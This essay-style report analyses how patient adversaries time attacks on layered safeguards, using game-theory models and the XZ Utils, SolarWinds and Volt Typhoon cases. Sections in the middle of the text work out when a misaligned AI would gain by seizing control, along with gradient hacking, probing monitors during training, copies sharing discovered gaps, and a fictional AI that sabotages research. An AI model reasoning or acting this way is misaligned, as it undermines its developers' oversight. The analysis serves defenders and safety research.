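In their own model, the attacker chooses a date instead of a threshold. An attack brings gains while it stays hidden and losses after it is discovered. They show that if these gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act at once or never, because no later date will be better.

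The model then lets the gains drift up or down at random from their last value. For Stuxnet, it uses a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8. Acting immediately is always best when the gains change little from one period to the next, but only about 35% of the time when the changes are five times as large.

That second result is flawed because Paulson and Griffin simulate the whole path of the gains and then pick the date that turned out best, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. Their figures for Stuxnet also imply that the worm was four times as likely to keep working if its makers used it as if they held it back. This could be true of an intruder that no longer needs the flaws it came in through, but it almost guarantees that the model will favor acting at once. Their point that the stakes depend on time is more important, especially for AI.

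### How safeguards change the timing

Safeguards can delay an attack or hasten it. Monitors and investigations reduce stealth by catching an attack after it starts, so a rational adversary waits for higher stakes. Patches, new passwords and similar changes reduce persistence by closing gaps the adversary hasn't used yet, so the adversary has more reason to act early.

With persistence at 0.8, improving detection enough to cut stealth from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the attacker's best threshold from 1 to 3. The attacker now ignores the two lowest levels of stakes, so the average attack has stakes of 4.5 instead of 3.5. The value of the resource falls by about two-thirds, to 4.29. If the defender then closes gaps fast enough to cut persistence to 0.2, the best threshold returns to 1 and the value falls slightly further, to 3.85.

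Both changes leave the attacker worse off, but they can have opposite effects on the number of attacks a defender sees. After installing a better monitor, a defender may see fewer attacks, partly because adversaries are saving their methods until the stakes are higher. After a campaign to find and fix flaws, a defender may see more attacks at first, as adversaries use their methods while they still can. Axelrod and Iliev expect the growing trade in undisclosed flaws to prompt earlier attacks in the same way, because each flaw stays secret for less time when more people are searching. They also warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low.

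The same reasoning applies when the prize is constant and the odds vary. An adversary's expected gain from acting today is the prize multiplied by today's chance of success, so for a patient adversary facing a stack of safeguards, an opening is like a very high roll of the die.

Adding layers can make waiting more attractive to an adversary. In the bad-day example, each layer misses 5% of acts on an ordinary day and 60% on a bad day, which is one day in fifty. An adversary that waits for a bad day is 12 times as likely to succeed as on an ordinary day if there is one layer, and 1,728 times as likely if there are three layers that weaken on the same days.

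Suppose an adversary cares only about whether it eventually succeeds, and loses its method if an attempt fails. On an ordinary day, it should act at once against one layer if its method has less than an 82% chance of surviving until the next day. Against three layers, that threshold falls to 3%. Closing gaps faster will therefore seldom provoke an early attempt against three layers, and will more often cause the adversary to lose its method before a bad day comes.

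Stacking safeguards still helps. If the method has a 90% chance of surviving each day, the adversary eventually succeeds 9.2% of the time against one layer and 3.3% of the time against three. But the defender sees almost nothing in either case, because the adversary is waiting.

Axelrod's article suggests another way to make waiting less attractive. Negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty on arms control or troop withdrawals into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever has a particularly good moment to break it. Someone who runs a stack could similarly stagger maintenance, staff holidays and software updates, so that no day is much better for an adversary than any other.

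### Why a misaligned AI might hurry

An AI may have less time than a government with a secret weapon. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives one unit of reward for each period it runs and that people may shut down in any period. The AI can end this risk by seizing control, which always succeeds in the model but subtracts from its reward.

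Suppose the AI values a reward in the next period at 99% of the same reward now, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. Staying obedient is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25 units

Seizing control means giving up this period's reward, after which the AI earns rewards with no risk of shutdown. Before its cost, this is worth

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99 units

The AI therefore gains by seizing control if doing so costs less than 48.75 units.

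A real attempt could fail. If failure meant shutdown and an attempt had no other downside, this AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make trying worthwhile. But if it expected its developers to replace it soon, with a 10% chance of shutdown per period, obedience would be worth only 9.2 units, and a chance of success just above 9% would be enough.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point without the mathematics. An AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might act urgently if it knew a new version would replace it, even if it wasn't sure its plan would work.

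Retraining could have the same effect as replacement. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI with a goal that is meaningless to people. Further training might swap this goal for another equally meaningless one, which would hardly matter to people but would be a catastrophe for the AI. Its developers might also abandon it for reasons it can't control, such as a better model or a change of chief executive. If waiting is this risky, the first attempt to take over may come from an AI that is still below human level at many tasks, and people may be able to defeat it.

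An AI might avoid this pressure by learning gradient hacking, which means steering its own training so that its goal survives. If it could learn this before it was able to attempt a takeover, training would give it no reason to hurry.

Competition from other AIs is another reason for an AI to act early. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a short post on an AI safety forum, considers an AI at roughly 70–120% of human ability. This AI knows that stronger AIs are coming and probably won't share its goals, so it has reason to act before they do. The post concludes that people can expect to see failed attempts before they face an AI that can succeed, unless AI progress skips that stage. Carlsmith describes a related problem for an AI in a second-tier company. If it waits for a general AI uprising, it may have to compete with many other systems and get little or no share of the power.

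People may also have a reason to strike first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes, from research on war, that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect today's terms later, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. An AI that expects people to reason this way has a motive to act first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to try to shut it down.

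Saklakov goes further and argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control. But this assumes each side knows the other's incentives. People have less reason to shut down a misaligned AI if it seems aligned, so hiding its aims gives it more time.

### Why it might wait

An AI's chances of success may improve a great deal with time, partly because it becomes more capable and partly because its position improves. This is the usual reason given for scheming, for instance in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI might turn against people once it had enough political or economic influence, controlled critical infrastructure, or had made people so dependent on it that they would give up control willingly.

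The AI may also depend on people, which could make an early takeover unattractive even if it would succeed. In Mohseni's model, an AI without human labour and infrastructure produces only a fraction *θ* of what it otherwise could from the same resources. Suppose that people need 30% of all resources to keep supplying this labour and infrastructure. An AI that leaves them this share gets 70% of the maximum output, while one that takes everything gets *θ*. Unless it can force people to go on working, the AI therefore gains by taking everything only if *θ* is above 70%. Mohseni names two developments that would end the AI's dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the supply chain for computing.

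How long an AI will wait also depends on what it wants. Carlsmith compares two AIs that want paperclips. One wants as many as possible. It could make perhaps a dozen now before its developers noticed and retrained it, or wait for a chance to take over and make 10<sup>70</sup>. Waiting is worthwhile for it even if that chance is very small. The other AI mainly wants at least one paperclip to exist, so it has little to gain from waiting if it can make one today.

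An AI may also care only about the near future. If it wants to collect gold coins over the next six months and can't escape for a year, waiting to escape doesn't help it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that AIs with short-term aims may be more common than ambitious schemers. A reward-seeking AI, for example, cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies don't share a goal. Redwood Research thinks such AIs would be easier to defend against at first, but that vastly superhuman ones would still be extremely dangerous. An AI with short-term aims would not be a patient adversary, but it might still exploit a weakness in the safeguards as soon as doing so served those aims.

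Replacing a model removes the threat only if its goals disappear with it. Carlsmith asks whether a future GPT-6 that couldn't escape would have any reason to behave well for the sake of GPT-8, which could escape. It might if it could influence how its developers trained GPT-7, and GPT-7 could do the same for GPT-8. It might also if models trained in similar ways tended to end up with similar goals. What matters then is how long the goals last, which could be through many replacements.

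Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests that developers change major parts of the training, such as the data, from one model to the next. This would make successive models less likely to share misaligned goals. In the timing model, it would lower persistence, which gives an AI more reason to act early, when its chances are poor.

### When the odds keep improving

Axelrod and Iliev's model treats each year as independent of the last, which suits a spy waiting for a war better than an AI that is growing more capable. Saklakov's model also leaves out growth. The AI's cost and chance of success stay constant, so it should seize control either immediately or never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances or lowered its costs.

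In a simple example, an AI would have a 1% chance of succeeding if it tried to take over now, and that chance doubles each period until it reaches 100%. Each period, there is a 60% chance that the AI, or a successor with the same goals, remains able to try. It can make only one attempt.

| Periods waited | Chance it can still try | Chance the attempt succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
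| 2 | 36% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 13% | 16% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 64% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |

The AI does best to wait six periods before making its attempt. But about 95 out of 100 such AIs would lose their chance before then, and their developers might never learn that they were misaligned.

The AI gains by waiting another period if the factor by which its chance of success grows, multiplied by the chance that the opportunity survives, is above 1. Here its chance of success doubles and the opportunity has a 60% chance of surviving, so the product is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the opportunity had only a 40% chance of surviving, the product would be 0.8. Developers could also leave that chance at 60% and strengthen the stack quickly enough that the AI's chance of success grew by only half each period, which would make the product 0.9. In either case, the AI should not wait. It might not act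 at all, because an attempt now would succeed only 1% of the time and a failure would warn the developers.

*Can the AI afford to wait?* describes the same trade-off between how fast an AI's goal decays and how fast its chances improve. The essay is cautious about applying this trade-off because doing so assumes a lot about how the AI reasons. In the replies, one commenter expects some of the first AIs capable of a takeover to try to break out too early and others to wait when they shouldn't. Another thinks an AI will behave quite rationally by the time it has more than about a 5% chance of succeeding.

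Growth also makes a simple threshold unreliable. In the example, an AI with a 16% chance of success should wait because its chance will soon double, but it should act at once if its chance has stopped growing. A developer who knew only the current chance couldn't tell whether the AI would wait or act. Axelrod noted in 1979 that a threshold rule need not be best in a broader class of models.

### Paying an AI to come forward

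A misaligned AI that has poor odds of taking over now and expects to be replaced might accept a deal that offers it something better. *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI in 2028, CoCo-Q, that wants to take power but knows it isn't capable enough. It finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none gives it a good enough chance to justify the risk of being caught. Meanwhile, it quietly sabotages research that might expose its misalignment or change its goals. It never attempts a takeover, and its developers learn nothing. They deploy a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

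Redwood Research thinks a deal with the AI CoCo-Q could have prevented this. The developers would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it knew about. Redwood focuses on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, because these have the most to gain from a deal compared with waiting.

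How much people must offer an AI in a deal depends on its chance of taking over and on how far it trusts them to keep their promise. Suppose an AI values control in proportion to how much it gets, and has a 1% chance of gaining all of it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that people will keep their promise, they must offer it something worth at least 5% of full control. An AI with the same level of trust but a 50% chance of taking over would turn down any offer, since it would value even a promise of full control at only 20% of full control. People could offer much less to an AI that wanted something modest.

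Trust is a problem on both sides. An AI can't sue a company that breaks a promise to it, which is one reason for the foundation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore separates what developers can check immediately from what they can't. They can often verify evidence of misalignment, but a promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to verify, so it is worth less to them.

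A deal may also be useful only briefly. Developers don't need one while their safeguards fully control the AI, and if progress is fast enough, the AI could go almost directly from that stage to being so capable that nothing they can offer would satisfy it.

It is also unclear whether an AI would want payment at all. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that it is an open question whether models can truly want anything, and that people may not know exactly what entity they are negotiating with. Some researchers reply that this doesn't matter if the offer changes the AI's behaviour. Even a modest change could be valuable to someone defending a stack of safeguards. If an AI reveals a gap that it is too weak to exploit, its developers can close the gap before a more capable AI finds it.

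## Can the adversary find the gaps without being caught?

An adversary can wait for a good moment only if it can recognise one, which requires information about the layers. In the bad-day example, an attempt made with that information is about 50 times as likely to succeed as an attempt at a random moment.

### Watching, reading and trying

Watching is the safest way to find gaps. Without doing anything a safeguard could flag, an insider may notice that reviewers answer slowly on Fridays, or that engineers switch off a monitor while they update it. But an insider who only watches learns mostly when people and systems are busy, and much less about which acts a filter would miss.

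Published documents are almost as safe a source. Developers describe their safeguards so that outsiders can judge them, but adversaries can read those descriptions too. For example, reports of OpenAI's isolation failure in September showed how long the company took to stop the work. An AI may have read such reports during its training.

A developer can't rely on keeping everything secret. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues), a study of attackers who must take over several systems at once, assumes that the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy except for the outcomes of its random choices. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For a stack of safeguards, this suggests that a developer can publish how the layers work but should keep their current state secret, such as which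 ones are down and which actions reviewers will check today.

Attempting an attack is the most informative way to find gaps, because it can reveal ones that even the defender doesn't know about. It is also the riskiest, since each failed attempt gives a safeguard a chance to catch the adversary. The adversary's progress depends on how much it learns from each failure and how the defender responds.

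### A lock with three dials

Suppose a stack works like a combination lock with three dials. Each layer has 20 settings, and only one lets a harmful act through. A random try gets past each layer 5% of the time and past all three once in 8,000 tries, as multiplying the miss rates predicts.

If the adversary can test each layer separately, it will find the right one of 20 settings after 10.5 tries on average, so three layers take about 32 tries. If it sees only whether the whole lock opens, it has to search 8,000 combinations, which takes about 4,000 tries on average. A fourth layer would add only about 10 tries if the adversary can test layers separately, but would make the search 20 times as long if it can't.

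Now suppose that each failed try has a 2% chance of ending the search, for example because the defender notices it and closes the adversary's account. When the adversary tests one layer, it is equally likely to make 0, 1, 2 or any other number of failed tries up to 19 before it finds the right setting. Its chance of getting that far is the average of the chances of surviving each number of failures:

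(1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁹) / 20 = 83%

The adversary has to find a gap in each of three safeguards without being caught, so its overall chance of success is 0.83³, or 57%. If it can test only the whole stack, the same calculation with up to 7,999 failed tries gives a chance of about 0.6%.

| Chance that a failed try ends the search | Success if the adversary can test each layer separately | Success if it sees only the whole stack's result |
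|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 69% |
| 2% | 57% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |

A stack therefore keeps its multiplying effect only while the adversary can't test its layers one at a time. Even then, the effect depends on someone acting on the attempts the safeguards catch. If nobody does, the adversary can keep trying until it succeeds. 4,000 tries might take a person months but a computer program only minutes.

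A system's responses can reveal which layer blocked a request. An error message may name the filter, or one layer may refuse faster than another. The adversary may also be able to buy a copy of a commercial filter and test it privately, with no risk of being caught. A defender can prevent some of this by returning the same answer, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request. But then users whose harmless requests are blocked can't find out why.

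Changing the layers' settings also helps. If every layer switched to a new random setting after each try, what the adversary had learned would be useless on the next one. Each try would have a 0.6% chance of success, even if every layer revealed its own result. The settings have to change before the adversary can find them, which in this example means within a few dozen tries. A defender can do this with passwords and guard rotas. It is harder with an AI filter, because a retrained filter may miss many of the same things as the old one.

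Real safeguards are often easier to search than this lock. The dial doesn't show when a setting is nearly right, but a filter that blocks one version of a request and gives a borderline result on another shows the adversary which changes to pursue. A layer may also have many gaps, and the adversary needs to find only one.

### When the attacker sees the defence first

Game theorists have studied Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker observes it before picking the best target. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues, 2022) notes that such games have guided security at American airports and ports, and the work of the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard. The usual advice is for the defender to make some choices at random.

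Suppose one guard protects two doors and always stops an attack at the door where they stand. Getting through the main door is worth 2 to the attacker, and the side door is worth 1. If the guard always stands at the main door, the attacker uses the side door and gains 1. If the guard instead chooses a door at random each morning, with a two-thirds chance of choosing the main one, the attacker gains an average of two-thirds at either door (2 × 1/3 at the main door, 1 × 2/3 at the side door), so knowing the guard's odds doesn't help.

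But this works only if the attacker can't see where the guard is each day. An attacker who can see the guard but can't choose the day gains 1 on two days out of three and 2 on the other, for an average of 1.33. The defender would have done better to leave the guard at the main door. An attacker who can also choose the day waits until the guard is at the side door, which takes three days on average, and then gains 2.

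Randomising can therefore backfire against a patient adversary, because it creates favourable days that the adversary can wait for. Randomising is safest when the defender makes the random choice after the adversary has acted. For example, a developer might draw a random sample of an AI's completed actions for human review. The AI can't wait for a favourable draw, but the review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

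Asamov and colleagues also model a site such as a stadium, with an outer and an inner ring of checks and several paths through them. Their adaptive adversary sees how much effort the defender puts into each check and takes the path with the lowest chance of detection. The best defence is to make the weakest path as strong as possible. In one example, they multiplied the flow of contraband by ten on two of the nine paths. This changed the problem of catching as much contraband as possible, but the best defence against the adaptive adversary stayed the same. That defence doesn't depend on which paths smugglers have used before, which makes it useful against an adversary that has not yet attempted anything.

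The model multiplies the miss rates of the two rings, which is valid only if they fail independently. It also lets the adversary choose a path but not a time. Asamov and colleagues suggest treating layered defence as a Stackelberg game with two rounds, one for each ring, but they leave this to future work.

### Taking back what the attacker may hold

A defender often can't tell whether an adversary has already beaten a layer. Someone who has stolen a password, for instance, may keep it for months without using it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete to control one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but neither can see who has control without moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their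 moves. For the defender, a move might mean changing the password or reinstalling the server's software.

The best schedule for these resets depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose an attack is worth the effort only if it gives the attacker more than ten days of control, and the defender resets the system every 20 days. An attacker who can find out when the last reset happened will attack just after each one and control the system almost all the time.

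The defender can do much better by resetting at random times, still 20 days apart on average. The timing should be memoryless, meaning that knowing when the last reset took place no longer helps the attacker predict the next one. By van Dijk and colleagues' formulas, the attacker's best response is then to strike about every 34 days, which gives the attacker control only 48% of the time.

Frequent resets can make the attacker give up altogether. If the average gap between resets is less than ten days, an attack takes more effort than the resulting control is worth, whether the resets are random or regular. Against a regular schedule, an attacker who can't see when the last reset happened gives up at any gap shorter than 20 days, because a blind attack lands halfway between two resets on average. In this example, the defender must reset twice as often to deter an attacker who can see the last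 reset.

Regular resets therefore work well against a blind attacker but very poorly against an observant one, unless the defender can make them very often. Defenders should probably expect an observant attacker. Someone with a stolen password can check whether it still works by logging in, but a defender who changes a password doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. Simulations by van Dijk and colleagues suggest that waiting a fixed time plus a random time between resets works even better against an observant attacker than a purely random schedule.

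Their main practical advice is to make resets easy. A company can restore a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, from a clean copy much more easily than it can rebuild a physical one.

FlipIt measures the share of time in control, which matters to a spy who wants to keep reading someone's messages. Van Dijk and colleagues say it suits attackers who want lasting control rather than those on a one-time mission. An adversary that needs only an hour to do irreversible damage would not mind losing control for half the year. Resets still help against it by making its means of attack less persistent.

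### Resetting a whole stack

Laszka and colleagues extend the game to several resources. In the version that matches stacked safeguards, the attacker controls the system only while holding every layer at once. The table shows the share of time the attacker is in control if both sides move at random times and take each layer equally often.

| Layers | Defender resets all layers together | Defender resets layers independently, attacker takes them together | Defender resets layers independently, attacker takes them independently |
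|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |

In the column for joint resets, the attacker also takes all the layers together. Ten layers then protect no better than one, even though the defender makes ten times as many resets. Laszka and colleagues therefore recommend changing such a system's cryptographic keys at different times. Many organisations do the opposite, for instance by updating everything in one maintenance window.

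Independent resets restore the multiplying effect only against an attacker who takes the layers one by one. With *N* layers, such an attacker is in control 1/2<sup>*N*</sup> of the time. An attacker who takes all the layers at once keeps control until the defender resets any one of them. With *N* independent resets, the average wait for the next reset is 1/*N* as long, so this attacker is in control 1/(*N* + 1) of the time. Stacking still helps, but adding a tenth layer lowers that share only from 10% to 9%.

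This result is a serious problem for the usual argument for stacking, since a patient adversary is the kind that would coordinate its moves. Even if ten layers are hardly better than nine in some respects, the attacker still has to spend resources beating all ten each time. Laszka and colleagues expect attackers to drop out in realistic cases because defenders can usually reset a layer with far fewer resources than an attacker needs to take it.

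### When to respond to an alarm

In the lock example, a 2% chance of ending the search made an enormous difference. But responding to alarms uses up resources, and an adversary can exploit this by causing false alarms, as the Provisional IRA did with its hoax bombs. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) treats intrusion response as a stopping game, in which each player decides when to act.

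The attacker chooses when to break into a computer network and when to leave. The defender has seven responses and must use them in order, starting with cancelling user certificates and ending with blocking all outside traffic, which also shuts out customers. The defender sees only alerts from an intrusion detector, many of which are false, and uses them to estimate the probability that a break-in is under way. The attacker can see those alerts and the defender's past responses.

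Hammar and Stadler prove that, under conditions usually met in practice, each side's best reply to the other is a threshold rule. The defender should respond once its suspicion reaches a certain level, and that level should be higher when it has fewer responses left. The attacker should break in only when a response is unlikely, and leave when one becomes likely. When both sides play well, they also randomise. A fixed threshold would be risky for the defender because an attacker who could see its suspicion could try to keep it just below the threshold.

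Hammar and Stadler then had a program learn strategies for both sides by playing them against each other, and tested the results on a replica of a network with 31 devices. They compared the learned defence with two fixed ones, both of which did worse as the attacker adapted:

- One followed the recommendations of Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. Break-ins lasted about three steps of 30 seconds each, compared with two against the learned defence.
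- The other responded to every alert. Break-ins lasted almost no time, but only because this defence tended to use up all seven responses before any attack began, ending with the one that shut out the customers.

The attacker did best when the defender thought there was about a 25% chance of a break-in. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, which is greatest at 50%, but that a defender this suspicious might use all its responses before the attacker could act. If they are right, a stack that constantly produces minor false alarms is a better target than a quiet one, so reducing false alarms would improve security.

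The game leaves out a lot. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), which presents an earlier version, Hammar and Stadler call their model simplistic because it covers only when the players act, not which actions they choose. Once inside, the attacker runs commands drawn at random, whereas a capable attacker would choose commands that avoid setting off alerts. But the game's attacker can also see everything the defender sees, which few real attackers could.

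### Decoys, and letting an intruder continue

A defender who catches an intruder can wait before throwing them out. Ejecting the intruder reveals that someone noticed, and van Dijk and colleagues point out that defenders may hide what they know so that the attacker doesn't switch methods. Watching the intruder may also reveal what they want and which gaps they know about.

A defender can study an intruder with little risk in a honeypot, a fake system that does no real work. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) works out how long to let an intruder move through a network that contains both honeypots and real systems. Only the defender can tell them apart. The defender can learn only a limited amount, and the intruder does some damage with each hour spent on a real system.

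While the intruder is on a honeypot, the defender should keep watching until there is nothing left to learn. When the intruder is on a real system, the defender should let them stay only if the remaining information is worth more than the damage they are likely to do before reaching the next honeypot. Suppose 60% of the systems are real, the intruder moves every hour, and they do 2 units of damage per hour on a real system. The intruder then takes 2.5 hours on average to reach a honeypot and does 5 units of damage in that time. If the remaining information is worth less than 5 units, the defender should eject the intruder.

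This reasoning assumes that damage builds gradually. If one hour on a real system could be catastrophic, then under the same rule the defender should eject the intruder from real systems immediately. Letting a suspected adversary continue therefore makes sense only where it can't do serious harm.

Decoys also make probing riskier. In the lock example, an apparent gap might be a trap that reports anyone who tries it. If decoys made a failed try end the search 10% of the time instead of 2%, an adversary that could test each layer separately would succeed 8% of the time instead of 57%. An adversary that suspected there were decoys might probe less, even if there were very few.

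### When the adversary is an AI

An AI searching for gaps would face different conditions from a human attacker, some of which would help the AI and some its developers.

Training could be the safest time for an AI to probe safeguards. A model may attempt its tasks an enormous number of times during training. If a safeguard is active and getting caught only lowers the model's score, getting caught doesn't end the search, as in the top row of the lock table. The model needn't intend to probe. If acts that get past the safeguard earn higher scores, training will make them more common. If developers score each safeguard's verdict separately, they also give the model feedback on single layers. They can reduce this problem by keeping some safeguards out of training, so that the model gets no practice against them.

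After training, many AI systems remember little or nothing from one session to the next, so they lose the main advantage of testing layers separately. An AI that found the right setting for one dial and then forgot it would have to get all three right at once, which takes 8,000 tries on average even if every layer reveals its own result. Forgetting helps the defender in the same way as changing the settings after each try. This protection disappears if a single session is long enough for 32 tries, or if the AI can leave notes for later sessions in files, code or messages. Developers who give an AI long-term memory to make it more useful may therefore also weaken their safeguards.

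A popular model may run as thousands of copies at once. If the copies can share what they learn, they can search for gaps much faster than one copy could. But if the developers catch one copy and treat its behaviour as evidence about all of them, they could restrict or withdraw the model everywhere. Catching one of 100 unrelated human hackers, by contrast, would do little to stop the other 99. If 100 copies each make one failed try, and the developers have a 2% chance of catching each try, they have an 87% chance of catching at least one.

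One careless copy could ruin the chances of the rest, which gives a misaligned AI a strong reason not to probe at all. It also means a developer who only closes the offending session gives up a large advantage. OpenAI responded more broadly to the isolation failure in September, pausing even though only one agent had been involved.

The speed of the response matters as much as its scale. If 8,000 copies each tried a random combination at the same moment, there would be a 63% chance that at least one opened the lock. The developers would catch about 160 of the failures, but that wouldn't help if the successful copy could do its damage before anyone reacted. Limiting how many copies can attempt a sensitive action at once would give the developers time to respond to the first failures.

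## What patient attackers have done to layered defences

In three well-documented attacks on computer systems, patient attackers worked for between 15 months and at least five years before anyone exposed them.

### XZ Utils: two years of helpful work

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. By early 2023 Jia Tan could publish changes without anyone else's approval. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, a new version came out with a hidden back door that could have given the attacker control of servers through SSH, the program administrators use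 to log in to computers remotely.

Several layers could have exposed the back door in XZ. Anyone could read the source code, automated tests looked for faults, and the organisations that assemble versions of Linux tried out new software before including it in stable releases. But these layers all relied on XZ's maintainer. As Andres Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), one part of the back door existed only in the packaged files sent to users, so people reading the public code would have missed it. In 2023 Jia Tan also changed how an automated testing service handled XZ, which made the service less likely to detect the back door later.

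SSH does not need XZ. Some Linux organisations had modified SSH to report its status to another part of the system, and the component that did this also loaded XZ's code. The security of remote logins therefore depended on a compression tool that one tired volunteer had handed over to a stranger.

None of these layers caught the back door. Freund worked on the database PostgreSQL and, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, didn't regard himself as a security analyst. He noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. After some weeks of odd symptoms, he traced the cause to XZ and published his findings on March 29, 2024. He thought the person who had published the changes was probably directly involved. Ivan Delalande (2024) quoted this judgement in a reply the same day and hoped that recent Linux kernel changes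 involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

By waiting, the attacker gained a position that no quick attack could have reached. But the back door circulated for only five weeks, mostly in test versions of Linux, and its discovery made the Jia Tan identity worthless. The attacker may have been in a hurry by the end. Developers were changing the shared component so that it would no longer load XZ automatically, which would have closed the route into SSH. They proposed the decisive change a few days after the first version with the back door came out, so it could have hurried the attacker only if they anticipated it. If that happened, the falling persistence of the route brought the attack forward, as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts.

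Defenders then removed the shared weakness. Solar Designer (2024) told the same mailing list that, within three weeks, the developers of OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, had written code that let it report its status without the component.

### SolarWinds: an update that every layer trusted

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. According to the company's investigation, attackers were inside its systems by September 2019, and perhaps as early as January of that year. They first tested whether they could insert harmless code into Orion. They then added a back door to updates that customers could download from March 2020, and removed their tools from SolarWinds' systems that June. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

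SolarWinds' customers included government departments and technology companies with firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion detectors. Their computers also checked each update's digital signature, which proves that a file comes from its stated maker and has not changed since it was signed. The update containing the back door passed this check because it came from SolarWinds. After installation, the other layers treated Orion as a trusted program with good reason to connect to much of the network. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks, which made it harder to link any odd behaviour to the update.

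The operation lasted until December 2020, about 15 months after the first confirmed break-in. Staff at FireEye, a security company that was among the victims, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, asked the employee about it, and learned that it wasn't theirs. Their investigation led back to Orion.

About 18,000 customers had installed the update, but the White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is roughly 0.6% of the customers they could have tried. This restraint fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker saves a method with low stealth for the most valuable targets. The attackers gained months of access to some of their targets, but lost all of it after breaking into FireEye, a valuable but unusually watchful target.

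### Volt Typhoon: access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners said in an advisory that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years (*PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*). The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water services, according to iTnews' *Chinese attackers camped on US networks for five years*.

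The group exploited flaws in routers, firewalls and similar devices, some of which the victims had installed to keep intruders out. Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024) reports that it then relied heavily on administrators' stolen login details to stay inside. Many layers are weak against such a login, because access controls let administrators through and monitors are unlikely to flag ordinary administrative work. The advisory adds that the group studied each victim at length before breaking in and continued to do so afterwards.

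Microsoft and the US government first described the group publicly in May 2023, but public accounts include little about how it was discovered. In the advisory, the agencies urged operators to search their own systems for similar activity, which suggests they didn't think they had found every case. The five-year figure applies only to some victims, so it is weak evidence of how long the group's access usually lasted.

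Volt Typhoon had gained little visible benefit from waiting. OODA Loop, a security news site, notes that the group's known activity was still limited to espionage. But the agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a future conflict, and John Hultquist of the security company Mandiant saw its interest in industrial control systems as a sign of the same plan. Stuxnet's makers had reason to act early, whereas Volt Typhoon's access would be most useful in a crisis that might be years away or never come. Waiting also carried risks. Shortly before the advisory, the US Justice Department dismantled a network of hijacked devices that the group had used, and the advisory made the operators it warned more likely to find the group.

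### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in the break-ins that Mandiant, a Google company, investigated rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The longer trend is downward, from a median of 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to Fixed Intel, a site that reposts security news.

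Defenders deserve some of the credit for this fall in median dwell time. In 2025, victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders told them in another 34%. In many of the remaining cases the intruders presumably revealed themselves, for instance with a ransom note. An intruder who announces the break-in after a week shortens the median even if the defence hasn't improved.

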